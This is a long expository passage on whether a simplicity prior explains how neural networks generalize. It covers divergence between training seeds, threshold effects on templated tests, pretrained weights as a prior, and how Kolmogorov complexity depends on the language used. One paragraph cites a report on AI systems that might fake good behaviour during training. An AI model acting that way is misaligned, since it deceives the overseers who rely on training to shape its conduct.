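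If unfinished training explains the split between runs, more training should shrink it. Suppose every run begins with the linear rule and half of the remaining linear runs switch in each 100,000 steps. After 300,000 steps, 12.5 percent would still follow the linear rule, and after 600,000 steps only 1.6 percent would. If runs are locked in, the share should instead level off. If training is unfinished, runs should also switch in only one direction, since runs that moved back and forth would not be converging on either rule.

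Some later results count against a general version of this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained their question-formation networks for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues had trained similar ones, and different runs of the six-layer networks still learned different rules. Some runs followed the linear rule even when all the other training sentences favoured the hierarchical one. The step size shrank steadily during these runs, so some networks may have stopped changing before they settled on a rule. Continuing the linear runs with a constant step size would show whether they eventually switch to the hierarchical rule.

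Network depth also affected the results in Murty and colleagues' experiments. Most training runs at intermediate depths eventually scored above 80 percent, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. A defender could say that the deep networks needed more training time, but this defence could be made for any failure unless it includes an estimate of how much time is enough.

The training objective also affects whether longer training helps. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* compared five objectives and found that only language modelling, where the network learns to predict every word, led consistently to the hierarchical rule. Learning to predict only the words of the answer often did not. The linear and hierarchical subnetworks the study found inside a single model persisted throughout training. A network that follows the linear rule may therefore already contain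 a working version of the hierarchical one, which would help explain a late switch.

In other tasks, even very long training does not help. The transformers in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) learned to combine known facts into new ones. They took about 50 times as many steps to become almost perfect on familiar kinds of example as they took to fit the training data, and they never succeeded on examples outside the training distribution.

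Researchers also need many seeds to study delayed learning, or grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured how often very small networks grok, using at least ten seeds for each setting. Single runs had suggested three conclusions, including that graphics processors suppress grokking, but all three were due to the choice of seed.

Unfinished training is a weaker objection to the simplicity view than lock-in is, because the prior still describes where runs end up if they train for long enough. But the prior alone can't predict the results of runs of ordinary length, which also depend on how quickly a network learns each rule.

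### Small differences near a decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. An item's margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. The classifier is right when the margin is above zero, and the decision boundary is where the margin equals zero.

Test items built from one template are nearly copies of each other. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The senator visited the judge" differ only in their nouns, so a network is likely to give them similar scores. Suppose that the scores for a template follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The accuracy then depends very steeply on their mean:

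| Mean score | Accuracy on the template |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2% |
| −0.1 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 98% |

If there are only two possible answers and the scores are log odds, a network at the top of the table gives the right answer a probability of about 45 percent on a typical item, and a network at the bottom gives it about 55 percent. The two networks compute almost the same function, but the first appears to follow the wrong rule and the second the right one. On a more varied test, the same shift would change accuracy only slightly. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2 and their mean rose from 1.8 to 2.2, accuracy would rise from 82 to 86 percent.

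A threshold can also make runs appear to fall into two groups when their scores form only one. Suppose the mean score on the template varies across runs in a bell curve centred on the boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 58 percent of runs would then have an accuracy below 5 percent or above 95 percent.

This would explain why the BERT runs varied widely in accuracy on swapped sentences but almost all failed on passives. If the typical score on passives is −1, a shift of 0.2 in either direction leaves every answer wrong. The runs' scores could vary equally on both kinds of sentence, but their accuracy would vary only on the kind with scores near the boundary.

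### Correlated test items

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, showed that answers on HANS do tend to change together. They fine-tuned BERT with ten seeds and divided the variance in accuracy between runs into two parts. If Cᵢ is 1 when a run gets item i right and 0 when it doesn't, then for N items

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

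The first sum is the variance that would remain if every item changed independently of the others. The second measures how much items become right or wrong together. On MNLI, the total standard deviation was 0.24 percentage points, and the independent part alone would have given 0.18. On HANS, the total was 1.51 points, and the independent part would have given only 0.10. Nearly all the variation on HANS came from items changing together, and the strongly correlated items formed blocks built from the same template.

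A threshold effect would produce correlated answers, but so would runs that learned different rules. A run that ignores word order should get every swapped sentence wrong, while one that uses word order should get them all right. The result shows that the answers vary together, but not whether the underlying difference between runs is large or small.

The results on one pair of items in the study are hard to explain by a simple shift in scores. "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" implies that the author encouraged the lawyer. "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not imply that the senators supported the manager. The covariance between the two items is 0.278, the highest possible value for ten runs, so five runs must have got both items right and the other five both wrong. A general shift towards answering "implied" would have raised accuracy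 on the first item and lowered it on the second. The runs seem to have differed in how they treated the two constructions.

Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy on HANS swung widely during training, so runs may differ because some happen to stop at a good moment and others at a bad one. To test this, they chose the best stopping point for each run using 80 percent of the HANS items and measured accuracy on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 64.3 percent, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points, which suggests that the stopping point explains little of the spread.

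### Real differences and luck on the test set

A run can also score well because the test happens to contain items that suit it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, estimated how much of the variation between runs is of this kind. For a test of n items, his estimate of the real variance is

n/(n−1) × (observed variance − variance expected if errors were independent).

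Apart from the small correction factor, this is the covariance term in Zhou and colleagues' decomposition. It estimates how much the runs would still differ if they were tested on unlimited items from the same source.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize whether one sentence paraphrases another:

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation |
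|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Real differences between runs account for about 7 percent of the variance for BERT-base and 86 percent for BERT-large. Jordan confirmed the contrast by testing whether high scores carried over to new sentences. The 15 percent of BERT-base runs that did best on one set of sentences were only 0.09 points better than average on another. BERT-large was unstable in training, and its accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between runs. That difference is real, but it already appears in distribution, so it is not seed-to-seed divergence.

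Training length also mattered. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several lengths. The estimated real standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.52 points after four passes through the data and 0.033 after 64. For familiar kinds of image, differences in overall accuracy between runs largely disappear when training is complete. The remaining variation is mostly independent from one image to another. For example, 36.2 percent of the fully trained runs recognized one difficult image and 60.7 percent recognized another. If the two were independent, 21.97 percent of runs should have recognized both, and 21.83 percent did.

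Luck on the test set cannot explain the large differences on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on a large collection of photographs and estimated that the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. His formula would also count almost all of the spread that Zhou and colleagues found on HANS as real, so a fresh set of sentences from the same templates would show much the same spread. But "real" means only that a difference would recur on similar items. In the template example, even a tiny shift in scores would count as real, because it would recur on every new sentence.

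### Telling the explanations apart

Accuracy alone cannot separate the three explanations, but other measurements can:

| Evidence | Early lock-in | Unfinished training | Threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores across runs | Two or more groups | Groups whose sizes change, or runs in between | One group near the boundary |
| Loss barriers | Low between runs that behave alike, high between runs that don't | May exist, but runs still get past them | Unrelated to which side of the boundary a run is on |
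| Longer training | Shares stay about the same | Shares move towards one rule | Accuracy may drift either way |

Barriers are most useful as evidence when runs start from the same pretrained weights, because networks trained from different random weights usually have barriers between them whether or not they follow the same rule.

The split between runs in question formation is not only a result of scoring each answer as right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss, which has no such cut-off, and the runs still fell into separate groups, as a statistical test confirmed. In their multiple-choice experiment, the loss also revealed groups that accuracy had hidden, because models with accuracy close to zero differed in how far they were from the right answers.

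Early lock-in is the best of the three explanations for the split in question formation, because the groups remained under a continuous measure and after training time was doubled. Unfinished training may still explain runs whose accuracy was fluctuating when training ended, as in some of Qin and colleagues' runs.

The BERT runs probably need more than one explanation. The barriers are evidence that lock-in explains the difference between the two clusters. A threshold effect could explain much of the variation inside the larger cluster, and the agreement on passives. Each run's average score on each HANS template would test the threshold explanation. If it is right, scores on passives should vary between runs about as much as scores on swapped sentences, but lie much further from the decision boundary.

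Neither random lock-in nor a threshold explains why so few networks learned to chain lookup tables. Chance alone should not produce the longer rule so often, and a threshold cannot turn a table of memorized answers into a method for finding new ones. Unfinished training would be the easiest explanation to reconcile with the simplicity view. If it is correct, the share of successful runs should rise towards 100 percent as the same networks keep training.

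## Pretrained weights as the real prior

The networks in the lookup-table experiment started from random weights, but BERT had already learned much about English before its hundred fine-tuning runs began. A defender of the simplicity view can argue that pretrained weights act as the prior for fine-tuning. A rule would then count as simple if it needed little beyond what the weights already provide, even if its description from scratch would be long.

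### The length of a rule given the weights

Let w₀ be the weights from which fine-tuning starts. The conditional complexity K(f | w₀) is the length of the shortest program that produces the rule f when the program can also read w₀. The prior then becomes

P(f | w₀) ∝ 2^(−β K(f | w₀)).

Marty and colleagues similarly note that, in their own score, the length of a rule's description depends on the learner, which may have built-in knowledge of the task. Pretraining is one way to provide that knowledge.

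Suppose a network must sort sentences into two classes, and two rules fit every training example. The word rule checks whether the sentence contains "the", and takes 50 bits to describe from scratch. The verb rule checks whether the main verb ends in "-ing". It takes 300 bits, of which 290 describe how to find the main verb. If the pretrained network already finds main verbs but offers no help with the word rule, the order reverses:

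| | From scratch | Given the pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Word rule | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Verb rule | 300 bits | 10 bits |
| Simpler rule | Word rule, by 250 bits | Verb rule, by 40 bits |

With β = 1, the word rule starts out about 10^75 times as probable as the verb rule. After pretraining, the verb rule is about a trillion times as probable as the word rule, even though the fine-tuning data are the same.

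The only general limit on such a shift is the amount of information in the weights:

K(f) − K(f | w₀) ≤ K(w₀) + a constant.

An image model with 86 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, could hold up to 1.4 billion bits. Pretraining could therefore reverse which of almost any two rules is simpler. This makes it hard to refute the reply that the pretrained weights are the real prior, because a defender can always suppose that those weights made the rule the model learned simple. To test the reply, researchers have to estimate K(f | w₀), the complexity of a rule f given the pretrained weights w₀, independently of the behaviour it is meant to predict.

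### How pretraining changes the preferred rule

Pretraining can change which rule a model learns. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with random starting weights and four pretrained language models on the same ambiguous training sets. The tasks were forming questions and turning active sentences into passive ones. In the passive task, the linear rule moves the second noun phrase to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the object. For "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", the linear rule wrongly produces "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses."

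All the models did well on familiar kinds of English sentence, with at least 95 percent of their outputs entirely correct. On unfamiliar kinds, they moved the word or phrase that the hierarchical rule requires this often:

| Model | Starting weights | English questions | English passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Random | 11% | 5% |
| Small transformer | Random | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | Pretrained | 87% | 100% |
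| mT5 (multilingual) | Pretrained | 99% | 100% |
| BART | Pretrained | 96% | 100% |
| mBART (multilingual) | Pretrained | 59% | 80% |

When the networks with random starting weights broke the hierarchical rule, they nearly always followed the linear one. Mueller and colleagues also randomized the weights of the pretrained models, and these versions mostly followed the linear rule too, so the difference came from the pretrained weights and not just from the models' size or design. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, since Murty and colleagues saw models switch to the hierarchical rule late in training.

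This result weakens the simplicity view. Ordinary English text contains the kinds of questions and passives that the fine-tuning data left out, so pretraining may have provided direct evidence for the hierarchical rule. The pretrained weights can still be treated as a Bayesian prior, since the posterior from one dataset can serve as the prior for the next. But such a prior reflects which rules worked on earlier text, which need not be the simplest ones.

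A network can also have a feature without preferring it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned the models on 20 ambiguous tasks, each of which paired a linguistic feature, such as the form of the main verb, with a surface feature, such as the presence of "the".

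In separate tests, most of the models could learn either kind of feature when only that feature predicted the label. The exceptions had fewer than 100 million words of pretraining, and they had trouble with only two of the four linguistic features. Yet when both kinds of feature fit the data, the models with up to a billion words of pretraining mostly relied on the surface feature. RoBERTa-base was the only model to rely on linguistic features with any consistency, and even it often used the surface feature. It usually didn't rely on whether a sentence contained "the", but it still tended to rely on whether the sentence was in title case.

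Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule. The model with a billion words of pretraining switched to the linguistic rule when those examples made up between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the data. The models with 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 percent, and the models with a million words never fully switched.

These percentages imply a rough size for the complexity gap between the two rules. A network that keeps the surface rule has to record which of the 10,000 training examples are exceptions. Recording k exceptions takes log₂ C(10,000, k) bits, where C(10,000, k) is the number of ways to choose them. That is about 110 bits for 10 exceptions, 290 for 30 and 800 for 100. If a network switches as soon as recording the exceptions takes more bits than the linguistic rule's extra length, the surface rule was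 simpler by 290 to 800 bits after 10 million or 100 million words of pretraining, but by only 110 to 290 bits after a billion. The true gaps would be smaller if networks give exceptions less weight than this, as they may. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, ignored exceptions in 5 percent of their data.

### Measuring what the weights make easy

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, came closer to measuring K(f | w₀). They used much the same measure as Marty and colleagues, which counts the bits needed to record labels while a network learns a feature, but they applied it to pretrained networks instead of fresh ones. The total is therefore low for features that the pretrained weights make easy to learn.

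Lovering and colleagues applied this measure to 20 pairs of features. Each pair combined a rule of grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb, with a shortcut, such as whether the noun before the verb is singular. They fine-tuned five kinds of model on data in which 0 to 50 percent of examples contradicted the shortcut. The easier the grammatical feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer such examples a model needed before it relied on grammar. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it even if no example contradicted the shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same kind of bias when models learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

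Lovering and colleagues note that a correlation does not show that models use a feature because it is easy to extract. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* provides the intervention needed to test this. Its small transformers learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never saw the cities' coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught the models to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

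When the researchers fed each city's true coordinates into the network's internal representation, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 percent. Shuffled coordinates left it at 17 percent. In another experiment, they took two networks that generalized badly and trained them to imitate the internal representations of one that generalized well. This raised their accuracy to 28 and 27 percent, whereas imitating the good network's outputs left accuracy at about 7 percent. The features a network has at the start of fine-tuning therefore affect what it learns.

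However, earlier training on structured data does not always leave a preference for structure. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter language models on strings of matched brackets before ordinary text. Across three seeds, this raised average benchmark scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points, but its effect on a test of English grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

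### Runs that share pretrained weights

If every run starts from the same w₀, then K(f | w₀), and therefore the prior, is the same for every run. The split formula still applies, with the complexity gap conditioned on w₀. Pretraining can change which rule the prior favors and by how much, but it does not explain why runs would differ. In the worked example, where the verb rule ends up 40 bits simpler, about one run in a trillion should follow the word rule. Yet McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT runs shared their pretrained weights and still differed widely on swapped sentences.

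In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues trained image models to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same or different. They trained each model on one kind of object (squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographed things) and tested it on all four. They used two architectures, a vision transformer (ViT) and the older ResNet-50, and started each from random weights, weights pretrained to label photographs, or weights pretrained to match images with captions (CLIP). They trained five runs of every combination.

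The CLIP runs within a combination started from identical weights and differed only in the order of the training batches. In two combinations, some of these runs generalized far worse than the others:

| | ViT trained on squiggles | ResNet-50 trained on characters |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy on new objects of the same kind | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Median accuracy on the other three kinds | 96.7% to 99.1% | 82.1% to 92.8% |
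| Runs that did much worse on all three other kinds | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If fine-tuning were a Bayesian sampler and the weaker runs had learned a different rule, these splits would correspond to preferences of about 2 bits and 0.6 bits. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but preferences above about 8 bits in the first case and 4 bits in the second would be hard to reconcile with the results. The pretrained prior must therefore have given the rules nearly equal probability, or the order of the batches must have overridden it. Tartaglini and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, in which the order of examples determines whether a network learns the general solution.

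None of the other 22 combinations of architecture, pretraining and training objects produced such a split on all three unfamiliar kinds of object. But if one run in ten follows a rule, there is a 59 percent chance that none of five runs will follow it.

The weaker runs may also have learned much the same rule with a badly placed decision boundary. When the CLIP vision transformer learned from handwritten characters, its median accuracy on squiggles was 55.3 percent, close to guessing. But when given one matching and one non-matching pair of squiggles, a typical run scored the matching pair higher 93 percent of the time. It could largely tell the pairs apart, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Comparing this ranking measure across the five runs of each split combination would show whether the weaker runs had the same problem.

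### Runs with different pretraining seeds

Networks pretrained from different seeds can have different priors. In the worked example, the verb rule takes 300 − s bits, where s is the number of bits that pretraining saves, so the two rules tie when s is 250. Suppose that s is normally distributed across pretraining seeds, with a mean of 250 bits and a standard deviation of 30. If β is 1, only about 11 percent of the pretrained networks will fall within 4.25 bits of the tie, where at least one fine-tuning run in twenty follows the less common rule. For each of the other 89 percent, nearly all fine-tuning runs will follow the same rule, which will be the word rule for half of these networks and the verb rule for the other half.

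A sharp prior can therefore allow wide divergence between runs if their pretraining seeds differ. Runs that start from the same pretrained network should agree, with disagreement mainly between runs that start from different ones. Researchers can check this by measuring how much of the variation comes from pretraining and how much from later training.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times and fine-tuned each of the resulting networks five times on MNLI. They then compared the answers of pairs of runs:

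| Test | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS pairs where the shortcut misleads | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on the HANS pairs varied by almost 20 points depending on the pretraining seed, but most of the disagreement about individual answers came from fine-tuning. Runs disagreed 11.7 percent of the time when they shared a pretraining seed and 18.1 percent when they did not. If a run answers "implied" with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the answer. The ratio of the two disagreement rates therefore gives fine-tuning's share of the variance, about 65 percent, and pretraining accounts for the other 35 percent or so. Pretraining may account for a larger share of the variance in overall accuracy, because some individual answers change at random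 and these changes largely cancel out in an average.

Pretraining mattered more in another test by Sellam and colleagues, which measured gender stereotypes. They trained networks to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely the networks' choices matched the actual proportions of men and women in each occupation. Accuracy was around 63 percent for every pretraining seed, but the correlation with occupational statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The pretraining seed explained most of this variation. However, the researchers froze BERT's weights in this test and trained only a small network on top, so the second stage could not change BERT's features.

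The city experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* gives the clearest support for the predicted pattern. The researchers pretrained 278 networks that differed only in seed, then allowed fine-tuning to change the whole network. The final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of each other, but accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning ranged from 7 to 50 percent. In the random sample of 43 networks, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6 percent of the variance. A smaller comparison, of seven networks with 14 runs each, gave 89.9 percent, but it included both very good and very bad networks, which raises the figure.

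The fine-tuning seed made a large difference only for networks on the borderline between generalizing and failing. A sharp prior would produce this pattern if it favored two competing rules almost equally in those networks. But even the best networks got half the mixed questions wrong, so fine-tuning did not simply select one rule or the other.

The same researchers found differences between seeds in real language models, using two model sizes from van der Wal and colleagues' collection. They taught the models facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Across seeds, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent for models with 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 percent for those with 410 million.

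A defender who attributes divergence to pretraining must still explain why a simplicity prior did not lead pretraining to the same solution each time. The 278 networks learned from the same data and reached similar losses, yet they formed different internal maps of the cities. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports divergence in larger models too. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds when researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, even if only the initial weights differed.

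The reply also needs a better way to predict which pretrained networks will favour which rule. In the city experiment, the best available measure was how easily a simple classifier could read the answer from a network before fine-tuning. The top-scoring 10% of networks included 7 of the 15 that later generalized well, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but the measure missed the other 8.

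A stronger test would use the 25 BERT networks. Researchers could apply the measure of Lovering and colleagues to two rival rules in each network, then fine-tune each network 40 times on data that fit both rules. If pretrained weights act as a sharp prior, runs from the same network should split between the rules mostly when the two rules score about the same on the measure. If the splits were unrelated to the difference in scores, that would count against the reply.

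### Networks with no pretraining

Runs that started from random weights also diverged in the question-formation and parenthesis tasks, so pretraining cannot fully explain divergence. A defender might treat the random initial weights as a kind of w₀. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen that gives this idea some support. When two image features predicted the label equally well, networks usually favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network.

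But random weights can rarely shorten a rule's description by much. If w₀ is random, the probability that it saves at least s bits is at most 2^(−s), up to a constant factor that does not depend on the rule. Ignoring that factor, a saving of 10 bits or more would occur in fewer than one seed in a thousand. Different random weights could therefore make runs choose different rules only if the rules were already close in complexity. If the same feature is the easiest to read in nearly every untrained network, as colour may have been in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, the initial weights would make the runs agree.

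## Whether simplicity is being measured in the right terms

Chaining two lookup tables takes far fewer bits to describe than memorizing each combination, yet only about 2 percent of the networks trained by Liška and colleagues learned to do it. A defender of the simplicity view can reply that the bits were counted in the wrong language, one that suits people and makes "apply one table, then the other" a short instruction. A network has to implement every rule in its weights, and a rule that takes one line of Python may need a large and delicate arrangement of them. If so, training did favour the simplest rule, and the researchers ranked the rules in the wrong order.

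### How far a change of language can move a rule

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. If U and V are two languages in which one can write any program, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting it in front of a V program gives a U program with the same output. The interpreter has the same length for every program, so the shortest U program for x is at most that much longer than the shortest V program for x. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

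*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) acknowledges that the constant c for Lisp and Python may be large. Switching languages can shift the lengths of two short rules by up to c each, in opposite directions, so the complexity gap Δ between them can shift by up to 2c. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits. If c is 200, the theorem allows a 10-bit advantage for one rule, which is decisive when β is 1, to become a 390-bit advantage for the other. Even the advantage of roughly 500 bits for chaining lookup tables is guaranteed to survive only if c is below 250.

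Contrived languages can change complexity values more, because the constant can be arbitrarily large, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out. For any given sequence, some machine makes its complexity minimal, which *LT^2C^2* (2013) treats as a basic problem for short sequences. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine on which a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length. A defender who may choose the language after seeing the runs can therefore make any rule the simplest.

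Unlike a general programming language, a neural network of fixed size can compute only some functions, so the theorem holds in only one direction. A program can run the network from a list of its weights, so a rule that takes few bits to specify in weights cannot be much longer in Python. But a rule that is short in Python may need a great many weights, or more layers than the network has. This asymmetry helps the defender, because in the puzzling cases networks failed to learn a rule that is short in Python.

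The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same worry in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He doubts that one can always ignore the constant, and he uses "simplicity realism" for the view that the various measures of simplicity all track one objective quantity. He thinks the view may have merit because different measures often give similar results, but he does not assume it.

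### Counting and nesting in two languages

The parenthesis task of Li and colleagues shows how easily the ranking of two rules by simplicity can be reversed. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

In a language built around running totals, a program for counting adds 1 for each opening parenthesis, subtracts 1 for each closing one, and accepts the string if the total ends at zero. A program for nesting needs the same instructions plus one to reject the string if the total ever falls below zero, so the counting program is shorter.

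In a language built around deletion, the program that checks for nesting is shorter than the one that checks for equal numbers of "(" and ")". The nesting program deletes "()" wherever it occurs, repeats this until nothing changes, and accepts the string if nothing is left. Only properly nested strings pass. A program that accepts every string with equal numbers must also delete ")(", which takes an extra instruction.

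Neither language is contrived, and the two differ by a single instruction in each direction. Finding out which rule is simpler for a transformer requires studying transformers.

### 270 parenthesis networks

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on 200,000 strings of up to 40 parentheses, with five passes through the data. They varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads (two settings) and the strength of weight decay (three settings, including zero). For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, one for each pairing of five sets of initial weights with three orderings of the data. Every network correctly labelled at least 99 percent of new strings of the kinds seen in training.

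They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of the two symbols but were badly nested. A network that counts accepts all of these, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 networks answer by the first symbol, the others count | All 60 count |
| 2 | Most lean towards nesting | Lean towards nesting more reliably |
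| 3 | Behaviour varies widely | Shift towards counting |

Exact counting was much more common than exact nesting. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every test string, and 61 of those had one layer. Only 28 rejected at least 90 percent of the strings, and three of those rejected them all. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

Changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, often moved a network's score by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. The runs had the same architecture, data and weight decay, so these differences are seed-to-seed divergence.

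### Five measures of the same two rules

The candidates for a better measure of simplicity do not rank counting and nesting in the same order:

| Measure | Simpler rule |
|---|---|
| Program length | Either, depending on the language |
| Circuit size | Counting, if size means the number of layers needed |
| Weight norm | Nesting at two layers, counting at one and three, to judge by the effects of weight decay |
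| Speed of learning | Counting |
| Volume of weight space | Requires an estimate for each architecture |

Circuit size is how much of the network a rule uses. A single attention layer can average over the whole string, which is enough to compare how many there are of each symbol. Nesting seems to need two steps, finding the running total at each position and then checking whether any total is negative. Li and colleagues' one-layer networks never learned nesting, and attention heads that tracked bad nesting never appeared in a first layer.

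Counting units instead of layers creates a new problem, because the count depends on the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared two ways of training the same network on modular addition. Ordinary training concentrated the calculation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in one layer. Evening out the strength of the learning signal across units spread the calculation over about 254. Both networks used the same method of addition, and the overall size of their weights differed by only a few percent. The first network is therefore much simpler by circuit size, but the two are about equal by weight norm.

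The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network can usually make its answers more confident by scaling up its weights, so a fair comparison between rules looks at the norm each needs to reach the same confidence. Weight decay favors rules that need a smaller norm, so its effects are evidence of which rules those are, though less direct evidence than measuring the norms.

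Counting is the simpler rule if simplicity is measured by speed of learning. Networks that settled on nesting generally took longer, and often did so long after they could label familiar strings. Speed is easy to measure, but it describes the course of training, and a network may still end with a rule it learned late.

A rule's volume is the chance that random weights produce it, which Mingard and colleagues call its prior probability. Random weights would almost never label 200,000 strings correctly, so comparing the volumes of these two rules requires an approximation, such as the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used.

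Measures of simplicity can also give different results for the same large image model. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) altered CLIP models in ways meant to make them simpler. An older measure, which tracks how much a model's output changes along a straight path from one image to another, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 for one model however strong the alteration was. Their own measure, which divides a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns by its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Chang and colleagues argue that the older measure cannot distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs.

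### Weight decay as a sharper prior

In Bayesian terms, a penalty on large weights acts roughly like a prior that gives small weights more probability. Let N(f) be the smallest squared norm with which a network can follow rule f, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. If one compares only the cheapest version of each rule, the prior odds are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(λ(N(B) − N(A))).

Doubling λ doubles the logarithm of the odds. The penalty therefore acts as the sharpness β, and a stronger penalty should magnify an existing preference without reversing it.

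The one-layer networks partly fit this picture, since weight decay turned a split into complete agreement. Without weight decay, 12 of 30 networks counted. If the runs are independent, this implies a preference for counting of at most about 0.4 bits, and possibly a preference against it. With weight decay, all 60 networks counted, which implies a preference of at least about 4 bits. Weight decay therefore either made a slight preference for counting at least nine times stronger or reversed which of the two behaviours was preferred.

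The results across depths are harder to explain this way. If weight decay sharpens a preference for small norms, then the nesting rule must have a smaller norm than the counting rule at two layers and a larger one at three. Li and colleagues conclude much the same, that penalties like weight decay, which they call regularization, promote systematic rules but the simplest rule depends on the settings. The type of network also matters. Every LSTM they trained rejected more than 60 percent of the badly nested strings, so none had learned to count.

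A defender can accept all this by defining complexity relative to the architecture. The prior may then be as strong as before, but the simplicity view does less to explain why networks generalize, which is its purpose. If "short" means one thing for a two-layer transformer and another for a three-layer one, the defender also has to explain why the world's regularities should have short descriptions in the terms of whichever network an engineer happens to choose.

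### The leftover first-symbol check

The 18 networks that relied on the first symbol are hard for any simplicity view to explain. The first symbol alone does not determine the training labels, so these networks must have used something else on strings like those in training. Their overall behaviour resembles a longer rule, which accepts a string if it has equal numbers of the two symbols and begins with an opening parenthesis.

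That longer rule fits all the training data, because every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis. But it is the counting rule plus a condition that the data didn't require, and in almost any ordinary programming language, an extra condition makes a program longer. If the condition adds 5 bits, a Bayesian sampler with β equal to 1 would produce the longer rule in about 3 percent of runs, but it appeared in 60 percent.

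Li and colleagues suspect that the check is a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that helped early in training and that later learning suppressed only on familiar strings. One-layer networks that ended up counting often went through a phase when their scores matched those of the first-symbol networks. Weight decay shrinks weights that no longer help, which would explain why no network trained with it kept the check.

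If we measure simplicity by volume in weight space, the untidy rule could count as simpler than the tidy one. Removing every trace of the check may require certain weights to be close to zero, while a wide range of weights would leave some trace of it. This account may be correct, but it gives up the preference for short rules and allows rules with unnecessary parts. If the check instead survives because the network happened to learn it first, the explanation is the order of learning, which a ranking of finished rules leaves out.

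### Grammars as an independent measure

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* measured simplicity independently of any network. Its description lengths for grammars appeared earlier as evidence about near-ties, but how the researchers obtained them also affects whether they measure the right thing.

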